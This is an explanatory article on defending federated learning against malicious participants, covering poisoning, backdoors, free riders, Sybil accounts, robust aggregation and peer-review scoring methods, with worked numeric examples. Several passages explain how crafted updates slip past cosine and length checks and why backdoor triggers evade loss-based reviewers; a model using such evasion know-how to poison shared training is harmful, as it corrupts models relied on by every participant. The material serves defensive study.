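# Peer evaluation in federated training: detecting and filtering malicious contributors over many rounds

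## What a training round is and how a participant can spoil it

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate participants, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server merges these changes into a new shared model, and the next round begins. Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

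Because the data never leaves its owner, the server cannot inspect the data behind an update. A participant can therefore send an update that damages the shared model for everyone, by accident or on purpose. One response is peer evaluation, in which participants test each other's updates on their own data so that harmful ones can be left out of the merge. The results from many rounds can also be used to judge each participant.

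### One round in numbers

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg). At the start of each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the participants. Each one makes one or more training passes over its own data and returns the updated model. The server averages these models, weighting each in proportion to the participant's number of training examples.

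Take a model with a single parameter, which currently stands at 10, and three participants. A has 100 examples and proposes to raise the parameter by 1.0. B also has 100 examples and proposes 2.0. C has 200 and proposes 1.5. The weights are a quarter, a quarter and a half, so the merged update is

0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5

and the parameter moves to 11.5. Now suppose that B sends −50 instead. The merged update becomes

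0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (−50) + 0.5 × 1.5 = −11.5

and the parameter drops to −1.5. A and C hold three quarters of the data and agree on the direction, but they are overruled by a participant with one quarter. A larger number from B would have dragged the result further still.

This weakness is inherent to averaging. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single participant can make the result of any weighted sum with non-zero weights equal any vector. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" machine is one that may behave in any way.) The paper adds that the server could cancel the harm by setting the offender's weight to zero if it could identify the offender, which is what peer evaluation aims to do.

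### Kinds of harm

An update of −50 among values near 1 is easy to spot. Most of the trouble comes from updates that look ordinary.

The least specific aim is to make the model worse on all inputs or to keep training from converging. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call this untargeted poisoning, as opposed to targeted poisoning, which lowers accuracy only on particular inputs. In a common targeted attack, a participant damages the model's accuracy on one class by training on examples of that class with the wrong labels. This damage is hard to detect from overall accuracy. If a model sorts images into ten equally common classes and loses half its accuracy on one of them, overall accuracy falls by only about five percentage points.

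A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) tested a backdoor on handwritten digits, with 20 malicious participants out of 100 and plain averaging. The backdoor worked on every triggered test image. On ordinary images the model's error was 2 per cent, against 4 per cent when nobody attacked, so the poisoned model would have scored better on an ordinary accuracy test.

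Free riders, by contrast, want the finished model, or a payment for contributing, without doing their share of the training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes free riders who use only a small part of their data or submit random noise. It also covers participants who train on a small dataset and claim it is a large one to collect a bigger reward. One free rider may harm the shared model only slightly, but the model learns nothing if all the participants are free riders.

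Sybil identities, several accounts controlled by one party, can multiply all of these. They matter most to defences that rely on a majority of participants, since one party could create that majority by registering enough accounts. Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, where a tiny fraction of thousands to billions of phones or sensors takes part in each round, from cross-silo training, where up to about a hundred institutions all take part every time. Sybils are a more realistic threat in cross-device training because a phone is much easier to fake than a hospital. Experiments commonly assume that 20 per cent of participants are malicious, but this figure is more a convention than an estimate.

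Some harmful updates are unintentional. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) notes that defective updates can come from software bugs, communication errors, or honest participants whose data differs from everyone else's.

### Honest data that differs

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every participant's examples are in effect random draws from one common pool. A model's error on any one participant's data then equals, on average, its error on all the data. This no longer holds when data is non-IID, and McMahan and colleagues allow for the error on one participant's data to be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the error on all the data. They treat non-IID data as normal in federated learning, since a phone holds one person's photos and messages and no one person is typical.

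Non-IID data makes malicious updates much harder to detect because honest updates also point in different directions. An update that differs from the rest may come from an attacker or from the only clinic that treats a rare disease.

### Robust aggregation

One family of defences replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules, both applied to each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example above, the median of 1.0, −50 and 1.5 is 1.0, and trimming one value from each end also leaves 1.0, so the parameter moves to 11.0 instead of falling to −1.5. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, works on whole updates. With n participants,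 of whom at most f are malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total as the merged update. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five participants.

These rules limit the harm within a round, but they can also make the model less accurate when every participant is honest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Cao and colleagues found that the error without an attacker was 16 per cent under plain averaging, 24 per cent under the trimmed mean and 54 per cent under Krum. They attribute the higher error to the rules throwing away good updates.

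Non-IID data makes this worse. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of participants hold the values +1 and −1 alternately. The true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum must both return +1 or −1, because no participant holds a value in between. The paper also reports a training test with 20 honest participants, in which some digits were more common than others and the digits were spread unevenly across participants. Plain averaging reached 98.75 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.90 and the median 80.36. The Krum and median models had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. When the data was IID, both rules came within about one percentage point of plain averaging.

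Karimireddy and colleagues address the failure of robust rules on non-IID data by putting the updates into random groups, averaging each group and applying the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble each other more than the original updates do. But one bad update corrupts its group's average, so with groups of size s the malicious share of the rule's inputs can rise by a factor of s. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) likewise notes that such preparatory steps can lower the share of attackers that a rule tolerates, and that they add computation. Not every rule needs this help. In the digit experiment, centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull away from a starting guess at the average, did no worse on non-IID data.

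Some of the loss seems unavoidable. For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average by 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the spread of the honest updates. With two attackers among ten participants (f = 2, n = 10), that factor is 8, and non-IID data increases the spread. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error. Its construction uses only two honest participants and one parameter to show that a rule can meet the formal definition of robustness and still leave the server minimising the wrong function.

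Robust aggregation also keeps no record of earlier rounds. The median discards B's −50, but in the next round it treats B the same as A and C. This matters most for small, steady manipulation. Karimireddy and colleagues point to attacks whose bias is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates until training fails. Catching them requires a record of what each participant sent.

### A test set on the server

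The server could also compare participants' updates with one it computes itself. In FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, the operator collects a small clean dataset of about 100 examples, and the server computes an update from it in every round. The server then gives each participant's update a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between that update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. It rescales every participant's update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

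Suppose that in the running example the server's own data suggests +1.2. B's −50 points the opposite way and scores zero. A and C both score one. The rescaling stretches A's 1.0 to 1.2 and shrinks C's 1.5 to 1.2, and the parameter moves to 11.2. (With a single parameter the participants can only confirm the server's answer. With millions of parameters their directions differ in detail, and those details carry what they learned from their own data.)

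An attack designed against the trimmed mean and the median raised their errors on CIFAR-10 to 72 and 75 per cent, while FLTrust's error stayed at 20. That result depends on the server's data being representative, however. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more and more of the server's 100 examples from one class. With 40 per cent from that class, FLTrust's error without an attack was still 18 per cent. With 60 per cent it was 21, but the same attack raised it to 63. With 80 per cent, the error was 90 per cent even without an attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

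So a server needs clean data that resembles what its participants hold, and often it has none. People use federated learning because the data is private, and public substitutes can be poor. For example, McMahan and colleagues observe that the language of text messages differs greatly from Wikipedia's. An operator can sometimes pay for a sample, and Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard for this purpose. Doing the same for patient records from forty hospitals seems harder. In *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the assumption that the server holds test data strong and, in many settings, impracticable. Some federations also have no central server that could hold the data.

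Designers keep making this assumption anyway. *GuardFed* (2025) describes a shift from comparing updates statistically to evaluating how well they perform, and two of the schemes it cites evaluate them on data the server collected. *SecureFed* (2025) tests updates on synthetic data, so it depends on that data being realistic enough. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) still scores each update by its accuracy on a fixed validation set held by the coordinator.

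### Letting participants judge

Between them, the participants hold all the realistic data. Peer evaluation sends them each other's updates to test, so the data stays where it is. If A adds B's update of −50 to the current model and runs the result on its own examples, the error jumps, and A can report this without revealing any examples. Published schemes differ mainly in who evaluates the updates and whose evaluations count.

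In the first arrangement, a server assigns the reviewers. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early version, and *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a later one. In FedReview, the server picks reviewers at random from the participants who sent no update that round, so nobody reviews their own work. The reviewers measure each update's error on their own data and send back rankings. The server combines the rankings and drops the worst-ranked updates. The server needs no data, but everyone has to trust it to pick reviewers fairly and count their reports honestly.

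A committee can also judge updates for everyone. In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020), the committee members sit out training for the round and score each update by its accuracy on their own data, and the median becomes the update's score. In *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (2021), the committee chooses which updates to merge, then hands over to a new committee elected from the participants who just trained. Blockchain-based schemes record the outcome on a shared ledger kept consistent across many machines, and their reviewers, usually called validators, often have money at stake. Committee schemes require most of the committee to be honest instead of relying on a single honest server.

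Alternatively, each participant can judge its neighbours and act on its own verdict. Soltani and colleagues cite two methods, FedFomo and L2C, in which a participant tests the models it receives on its own data and sets its own weights for merging them. These methods were meant to fit a model to each participant rather than to defend against attacks, but the same test can keep a harmful update out. This approach leaves no vote to rig, but it also produces no common verdict, so one neighbour may accept an update that another rejects. A participant with narrow data also judges every update by that data alone.

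Whichever arrangement they choose, the builders of a scheme face roughly the same tasks in roughly the same order. They need a way to score updates and to tell whether a low score signals poisoning or unusual but honest data. They have to choose reviewers, combine reports that disagree, and catch reviewers who lie, since an attacker who can send false updates can also send false reviews. They must also decide whether to keep a record of past verdicts. FedReview deliberately keeps none, because it lets participants leave and rejoin under new identities; other schemes turn past verdicts into a reputation and use it to decide whom to exclude. Testing updates takes computing time and bandwidth, and it reduces privacy because reviewers must see individual updates that would be hidden by secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum. Finally, builders must test the whole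 scheme against attackers who know how it works.

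## How to score another participant's update

A reviewer has the current shared model, a proposed update and some data of its own, and must produce a score that helps decide whether the update is merged. Some scores come from running the updated model on test examples, some measure only the update itself, and others compare the merged model with and without the update.

In the formulas below, θ stands for the parameters of the current shared model, Δ for the update, and L(θ) for the model's average loss on the reviewer's test examples. Loss measures prediction error more finely than accuracy does. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives about 2.3.

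### Loss after the update, and change in loss

The simplest score adds the update to the model and measures the result:

loss after the update = L(θ + Δ)

FedReview uses this score. The reviewer needs labelled examples and runs the updated model once on each, with no training. This is enough to detect updates that badly damage the model. Zheng and colleagues tested it with 20 per cent of participants malicious, who reversed their updates and scaled them to five times the normal size. On CIFAR-10, the final model reached 84.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.8 per cent for plain averaging with no attack. The median and the trimmed mean ended at 10 and 11 per cent, about as good as guessing.

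The number means little outside its own round, however, because the loss falls as the model learns. Suppose a reviewer measures these losses for the three participants of the earlier example, with B again the attacker:

| | Round 5 | Round 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 1.80 | 0.400 |
| After A's update | 1.50 | 0.390 |
| After B's update | 1.95 | 0.550 |
| After C's update | 1.62 | 0.395 |

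B's harmful update in round 60 leaves a much lower loss than A's good update in round 5. Any fixed loss threshold that accepts A's update therefore also accepts B's. Refiner, a blockchain-based scheme that Soltani and colleagues describe, accepts updates whose loss is below a set threshold, so someone has to keep lowering the threshold as the model improves.

Subtracting from the loss before the update gives a more useful number:

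change in loss = L(θ) − L(θ + Δ)

A positive value means the update helped on this data. A's score falls from +0.30 in round 5 to +0.01 in round 60, C's falls from +0.18 to +0.005, and B's is −0.15 in both rounds. The method requires one extra evaluation of the current model per round, however many updates there are. Gauntlet, a scoring scheme for language-model training that anyone can join, bases its LossScore on the same difference.

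Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, gave an early version with a penalty for large updates. A participant sends a gradient u, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the model takes a step of size γ against it:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments use ρ = 0.0005, so if two gradients each lower the loss by 0.10 but have squared lengths of 10 and 100, they score 0.095 and 0.05. The penalty favors short updates because they do less harm if the test result is wrong. The server then averages the highest-scoring updates.

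This kind of test does not need an honest majority, because it compares each update with data instead of with the other updates. Xie and colleagues trained a model on 20 machines, 12 of which sent the negative of their true gradient. Their test, Zeno, kept training from diverging, while the other rules they tried (averaging, the median and Krum) did not. But the server ran the test, using examples drawn from the same distribution as everyone's data. A participant who has only the photos on one phone does not have such a sample.

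An average loss can also hide harm that affects few of the test examples, and it cannot detect behaviour that none of them triggers, such as a backdoor. It doesn't detect copying either, because a copy of a good update gets the same score as the original.

Reviewers should test the update as it arrived, before any retraining. In VBFL, a blockchain-based scheme, validators retrain each update on their own data before measuring the change in accuracy. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, found that on IID data VBFL caught none of the updates to which attackers had added random noise. According to them, a single pass of retraining repaired the damage before the validator measured it.

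### Ranks within a round

When updates are scored by change in loss, a score of zero always means that the update made no difference, but the size of the scores still changes over the rounds. In the table above, A's honest improvement shrinks from 0.30 to 0.01. A minimum required improvement of 0.05 would therefore work in round 5 but reject everyone in round 60.

The reviewer can avoid this by sorting the round's updates and reporting only their order, which is A, C, B in both rounds. For a single reviewer, loss after the update and change in loss always produce the same order, because L(θ) is the same for every update. A scheme that uses only ranks can therefore skip the baseline measurement. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a study of how to value training data, notes that many applications, including detecting bad data, use only the order of the scores.

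Ranks also stop one extreme loss from distorting the other participants' scores. *SecureFed* divides each loss by the largest loss in the round and subtracts the result from one. If a fourth participant sends an update that drives the loss to 50 in round 60, A gets 0.992 and B gets 0.989, so B's harmful update scores almost as high as A's. A ranking would put the fourth participant last and leave the order of the others unchanged.

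The price is that a rank hides the margin. A and C differ by only 0.005 in round 60, and a slightly different test sample could swap them. Someone also comes last in every round, even when everyone is honest. A ranking therefore has to come with an estimate of how many updates are bad. FedReview's reviewers count the losses above

m + k × s

where m is the median loss of the round's updates, s is the median distance of those losses from m, and k is 1 by default. This default is strict. If honest losses spread evenly around their median, about a quarter of them lie above the cut-off when nobody is attacking. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues this cost little accuracy: with no attacker, FedReview ended 0.6 percentage points below plain averaging on one of four datasets and slightly above it on the other three. It could cost more where the discarded participants hold data that nobody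 else has.

### Loss by class

Suppose that 90 per cent of a reviewer's examples belong to one class and 10 per cent to another. An update lowers the loss on the common class by 0.10 and raises it on the rare class by 0.50. The average change in loss is

0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.09 − 0.05 = +0.04

so the update looks like an improvement. The remedy is to compute the change separately for each class:

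change for class i = average loss of θ on class i − average loss of θ + Δ on class i

This gives +0.10 and −0.50, and the harm is obvious.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a milder correction for non-IID data, testing on a sample with the same number of examples from each class. In the case above, the average then becomes (0.10 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.20, and the update fails. But balancing works here only because there are two classes. With ten classes, of which nine improve by 0.10 and one worsens by 0.50, the balanced average is +0.04 again, and the problem is visible only in the result for the worst class.

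*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with attackers who mislabelled one class. Its reviewers test blends of several participants' updates instead of single updates. The final model recognised 83.6 per cent of the images in the attacked class when the server ranked candidates by their worst class, compared with 73.0 per cent when it ranked them by the mean over classes.

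The same paper tried per-class accuracy in place of per-class loss. The final model then recognised only 25.3 per cent of the attacked class, compared with 88.7 per cent using loss. The filter also let through 26 per cent of the malicious candidates, compared with none using loss. A plausible reason is that accuracy falls only when a prediction flips from right to wrong, whereas loss rises when the model becomes less sure of the right answer. The worst-class rule scored 83.6 per cent in one of these experiments and 88.7 in the other, so results seem to vary by several points between runs. Its ten-point advantage over the mean is therefore less certain than the sixty-point advantage of loss over accuracy.

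Per-class scores can only be computed if the test data is divided into classes. A reviewer of a language model would have to divide its test text in some other way, perhaps by language or subject, and would miss any harm that the division does not isolate.

### Length and direction

A reviewer without suitable test data can still compare an update with the other updates it has received. Two measurements are standard:

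length ratio = ‖Δ‖ / (median length of the other updates)

cosine = (Δ · d) / (‖Δ‖ × ‖d‖)

The reference direction d can be the coordinate-wise median of the other updates. The cosine between Δ and d is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Cosine similarity and the length ratio each detect a change that the other misses. Suppose a model has two parameters and the typical honest update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Reversing its sign gives (−3, −4). The length is still 5 because squaring removes the minus signs, so the length ratio is a normal 1, but the cosine is −1. Making the honest update ten times larger gives (30, 40). The cosine is still 1 because the formula divides by the length, but the length ratio is 10.

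PoCQ tests both the length and the direction of an update. It computes the length ratio for each of the model's four weight matrices and rejects the update if at least two ratios fall outside the range 0.1 to 2.5, or if the cosine is below −0.1. The lower limit of 0.1 catches free riders who send almost nothing. Abed and colleagues ran PoCQ with 20 participants, four of them malicious, on images of colon tissue. When the attackers added random noise to their updates, the length test raised 5.28 flags per round and the direction test raised none. When they reversed their updates, the length test raised 0.36 flags per round and the direction test raised 6.20. The direction test misses noise because a random direction among 1.66 million parameters is almost at right angles to any given reference, so adding noise pulls the cosine towards zero but rarely below it.

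Most updates with weak noise passed both tests. PoCQ excluded 13 per cent of them, compared with 93 per cent when the noise level was doubled. The weaker noise seems to have done little damage, though, since plain averaging reached almost the same accuracy at both levels.

Updates crafted to stay within the honest range are harder to detect. Against one such attack on non-IID data, PoCQ rejected none of the malicious updates. Their average cosine was 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so they looked more typical than the honest ones. With a fifth of the participants malicious, failing to reject these updates lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The test also depends on the reference being mostly honest. When 10 of the 20 participants reversed their updates, PoCQ rejected 96 per cent of the honest updates, and accuracy fell to 13 per cent.

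Neither measurement shows whether an update improves the model. Designers also disagree about whether a long update is a good sign. Zeno subtracts points for length, while SecureFed adds them, using a formula tested only on IID handwritten digits with 20 participants and three rounds. Soltani and colleagues describe a method that also favours large changes, on the grounds that participants with IID data move the model further. An unusually short or long update is better treated as a reason to look closer than as a measure of quality.

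Cosine similarity is a poor measure of contribution. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok et al., 2026) compared cosine rankings of nine participants with rankings by Shapley value, a measure of contribution explained below. On four image datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.00 and 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This may be partly because the paper's cosine formula compares whole models instead of updates. Two models that started from the same parameters have nearly parallel parameter vectors, whatever their updates were.

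### Marginal contribution

All the scores so far judge an update alone or against its neighbours. Marginal contribution asks how much worse the merged model would be without it. Let v be the value of a merged model, for example its accuracy or its reduction in loss on test data. The leave-one-out score of participant i is

LOO(i) = v(all updates) − v(all updates except i's)

A malicious update should score below zero because the merged model performs better without it. RONI (reject on negative influence) uses this idea and discards any update whose score falls below a threshold.

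Leave-one-out breaks down when participants contribute the same thing. Suppose that A and B are the only participants and send identical updates, each of which lowers the loss by 0.20. The average of two identical updates is the same update, so merging both also lowers the loss by 0.20. Taking A out changes nothing, and A scores 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. So does B. A server that dropped everyone with a score of zero would lose the entire improvement. With other participants in the round, both scores are usually near zero instead of exactly zero, because removing A shifts the weights of the rest a little. (Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract A's share without averaging the remaining updates again. Removing A then makes the whole step smaller, and A may get some credit after all.)

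The same thing happens with single training examples. In a small demonstration in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only the example with no similar example near it had a nonzero leave-one-out score. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) used leave-one-out scores to search three datasets for mislabelled examples. The scores worked reasonably well with one of the three models, but were about as good as checking examples at random with the other two.

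The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, fixes this by considering every group that a participant could have joined. For n participants it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of participants in S. The weights have a simple meaning. Imagine the participants joining in a random order; φ(i) is the average improvement at the moment when i joins. In the example, A joins first half of the time and adds 0.20, and joins second half of the time and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is 0.10, and so is B's. The values of all participants always add up to the value of the full merge, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment.

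The number of groups makes these values hard to compute. Each participant is either in a group or out of it, so n participants form 2ⁿ groups, and each additional participant doubles the number of merged models to evaluate. Ten participants need 1,024 evaluations, 20 need about a million and 30 about a billion. Some definitions also require a complete training run for each group. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), which computes these values as a reference for networks without a server, stops at eight participants and ten rounds for this reason.

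People usually estimate the Shapley value from a sample of random joining orders. With 20 participants, 200 orders take 4,000 evaluations instead of about a million. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number further by stopping partway through an order once further additions barely change the result.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a shortcut that takes less computation. They average the leave-one-out score with the improvement in the current model when only that participant's share of the merge is applied, which is in effect a change-in-loss score. For two participants, this average is exactly the Shapley value. With nine participants, its rank correlation with an approximate Shapley value was between 0.89 and 0.94 on the four datasets. The correlation for leave-one-out alone was between 0.55 and 0.82, and it fell to between 0.43 and 0.68 with 15 participants.

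Even an exact Shapley value has weaknesses as a filter. It gives equal credit for equal contributions, so if B copied A's update, B still gets 0.10. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves the corresponding result for someone who copies a whole dataset. Sybil identities make this problem worse. If one party submits A's update from three accounts, A and the three accounts each get 0.05, and that party collects three quarters of the reward.

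Shapley values also depend on how the server merges updates. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the same participant's value can differ greatly between aggregation rules. *FedRandom* (2026) averages the values over several rules. This should make them steadier, but it assumes that each rule gives a noisy estimate of a single true contribution, which may not exist.

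A negative value does not prove bad intent. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. They suspect that its patients were unusual. Age is the best predictor of the disease in the general population, but it did not separate the sick from the healthy in Nottingham.

### How many examples a reviewer needs

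Every score that uses test data is an estimate from a sample. The change in loss is an average over examples, so its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is the standard deviation of the per-example changes divided by the square root of the number of examples.

Suppose the standard deviation of the per-example changes is 0.5. With 100 examples, the standard error is 0.05, so the average improvement of 0.04 in the two-class example is indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 examples. The harm to the rare class is much easier to detect, even though only ten of the 100 examples belong to it. The standard error for those ten is 0.16, and their average change of −0.50 is more than three times that size.

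Detecting crude faults takes very little data. Zeno's experiments used four test examples per round, and a single example still worked against participants who trained on wrong labels. But the server had representative data, the faults were obvious, and the result was averaged over many updates and rounds. It doesn't show how much data a reviewer needs to judge one participant fairly, especially late in training, when honest updates differ by thousandths.

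Scoring an update by its worst class makes it more vulnerable to noise. Suppose an honest update improves all ten classes by 0.10 and is tested on ten examples of each. With a standard error of 0.16 per class, the lowest of the ten measurements will typically be around −0.14 by chance. A rule that rejected every update with a negative class score would therefore reject most honest participants. Comparing worst-class scores within a round is safer because roughly the same noise affects all updates. FLShield does this and also sets a minimum and a maximum number of test examples per class. Reviewers leave a class blank if they have fewer examples than the minimum. Kabir and colleagues expect that exceeding the maximum would slow testing without improving protection much.

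Two practices reduce the noise or the bias with little extra work. A reviewer should test all of a round's updates on the same examples, so that an unusually hard sample does not count against only one participant. It should also choose those examples after the updates arrive, as Zeno does, so that nobody can tailor an update to them. Examples the reviewer has never trained on are preferable, because a model may fit its old training examples too well for their loss to be informative.

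### Matching the score to the situation

A reviewer can combine the scores, for example by running the length and direction tests, which take little compute, on every update and then measuring the loss of those that pass.

| Situation | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer needs to order the updates of one round | Loss after the update | The numbers mean nothing in other rounds |
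| Reviewers have representative data and want to know whether an update helps | Change in loss | Gains on common classes can hide harm to rare ones |
| Scores drift during training, or reviewers' data differs in difficulty | Rank within the round | Someone always comes last, and near-ties look like real gaps |
| An attacker may target one class | Change in loss per class, ranked by the worst class | Needs enough examples of every class |
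| Reviewers lack suitable data or computing time | Length and direction together | Crafted updates pass, and most of the reference updates must be honest |
| The server wants a quick check on one participant's effect on the merge | Leave-one-out | Useful participants with similar updates score near zero |
| A small group wants to divide a payment | Shapley value, estimated by sampling beyond about ten participants | Copies share the credit, and the cost is high |

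## Telling unusual honest data from poisoning, and finding backdoors

A score based on test data only measures how an update changes the model's performance on that data. Reviewers can therefore give an honest participant a bad score because they have no examples of the inputs its update helps with, and give a backdoored update a good score because they have no examples of the inputs it harms.

### A hospital with a rare disease

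Suppose ten hospitals of equal size train a model that sorts scans into five diagnoses. Four of the diagnoses are common at all ten. The fifth is a rare disease that only hospital H treats, and it accounts for 30 per cent of H's scans and none of the other hospitals' scans.

On scans that show the rare disease, the current model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.02, a loss of 3.9. H's update raises the probability to 0.40 and lowers the loss to 0.9, an improvement of 3.0. It also raises the loss on the common diagnoses by 0.02, because the model now sometimes mistakes them for the rare disease. Every other hospital's update lowers the loss on the common diagnoses by 0.01 and leaves the loss on the rare disease unchanged.

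When the other nine hospitals review the round, each of them measures −0.02 for H and +0.01 for everyone else. H comes last in all nine reviews. Taking the median of the reviews doesn't help, because nobody is lying, and neither do larger test samples. But on the scans of all ten hospitals together, 3 per cent of which show the rare disease, the change in loss from H's update would be

0.97 × (−0.02) + 0.03 × 3.0 = +0.07

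This is about seven times the improvement from any other hospital's update.

If the server removes hospital H, the model never learns the rare disease and misdiagnoses every patient who has it. Overall accuracy falls by at most three percentage points, and accuracy on the other nine hospitals' test data doesn't fall at all, so those hospitals can't detect the mistake by testing the model.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in training. One honest participant had correctly labelled photos of aeroplanes that looked unlike anyone else's. Krum rejected an attacker's updates but also this participant's, and the final model did poorly on those aeroplanes. With no defence, training included updates from both.

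According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may also switch between groups of honest participants on non-IID data, or pick an attacker positioned between them. Defences that rely on trusted test data also become much less effective when data is highly non-IID, according to *FedGuard* (2025). *FedIDM* (2026), which evaluates updates on small generated datasets, lost accuracy as the data became more non-IID.

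### Ways to avoid excluding the hospital

One remedy is the class-balanced test sample that Zheng and colleagues recommend. On a balanced sample of all five diagnoses, H's update would score 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 3.0 = +0.58. But the nine hospitals have examples of only four diagnoses, so they would still measure −0.02 after balancing. Balancing therefore helps only when reviewers have at least a few examples of the rare diagnosis. A reviewer with none should leave that class blank, as in FLShield, and the server should treat the blank as missing information, not as a sign that the update has no benefit.

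Another remedy is to choose reviewers whose data suits the update. Zhao and colleagues do this when data is non-IID. Their reviewers answer only yes or no to whether the model classifies each class correctly, so a dishonest reviewer can't sway the result with one extreme score. The server then gives less weight to updates that draw many complaints. The scheme assumes that several participants hold each class. Two hospitals that treated the rare disease could test each other's updates, but H has no such partner, and letting it review its own update would defeat the purpose. A dishonest participant could also claim to hold a rare class in order to review an accomplice's update.

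Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, change the score itself. The server tests every updated model on a small balanced dataset and gives extra credit for improving the classes on which the models do worst. Participant d's score is a sum over the classes k:

score(d) = Σ [ b(k) × s₁ × (L̄(k) − L(k, d)) / MAD(k) + C × s₁ ]

b(k) = the larger of 1 and (L̄(k) / L̄)^s₂

L(k, d) is the loss of d's model on class k, L̄(k) is the average of that loss over all participants, and L̄ is the average loss over the whole test set. MAD(k) is the mean absolute deviation of the losses on class k, which measures how spread out they are. The server then averages the updates, weighted by score.

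The experiments use s₁ = 3 and C = 3, so an average participant gets 9 points per class. The exponent s₂ starts at 3, and the server adjusts it each round by trying five values and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss. Suppose the average loss on the rare disease is twice the overall average. Then b = 2³ = 8. If H beats the average on that disease by one mean deviation, it gains 8 × 3 = 24 points. If it falls short by one mean deviation on each of the four common diagnoses, it loses 4 × 3 = 12. H ends up with 57 points, compared with 45 for an average participant, so it gets more weight instead of less.

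The extra weight matters because just accepting an unusual update may not be enough. Valadi and colleagues removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 70 per cent of the participants. With most of the methods they tried, accuracy on those classes stayed near zero, even though the other 30 per cent of participants had examples of them. FedVal learned both classes. In a test on handwriting from 3,597 people, it raised accuracy on lower-case letters, the least common group, from 32 per cent under plain averaging to 53 per cent, while accuracy on the common characters stayed similar. In a test on census data, it raised the share of high earners correctly identified in the worst-served groups from 19 to 50 per cent. It did so only after the researchers had added those groups to the score, so an operator has to know which groups to look for.

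In FedVal the server holds the test data, so it is not peer evaluation. About ten examples per class were enough in the experiments, but for the rare disease those scans would have to come from H. If H can release them, the problem is largely solved, but if privacy rules forbid it, FedVal cannot measure H's contribution. Someone independent would also have to check the labels, since an attacker could supply mislabelled examples of an invented rare class and then score very well on them.

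### Why loss scores miss backdoors

Suppose that a backdoored update lowers the loss on ordinary inputs by 0.01 and raises it on inputs with the trigger from 0.1 to 5.0. If a share p of the reviewer's examples contains the trigger, the measured change in loss is

(1 − p) × 0.01 − p × 4.9

This is negative only if p is above 0.002, or one example in 500. The attacker will normally choose a trigger that nobody's data contains. Then p is zero and the update scores +0.01, the same as an honest one. Scoring by class gives the same result because the triggered examples are missing from every class.

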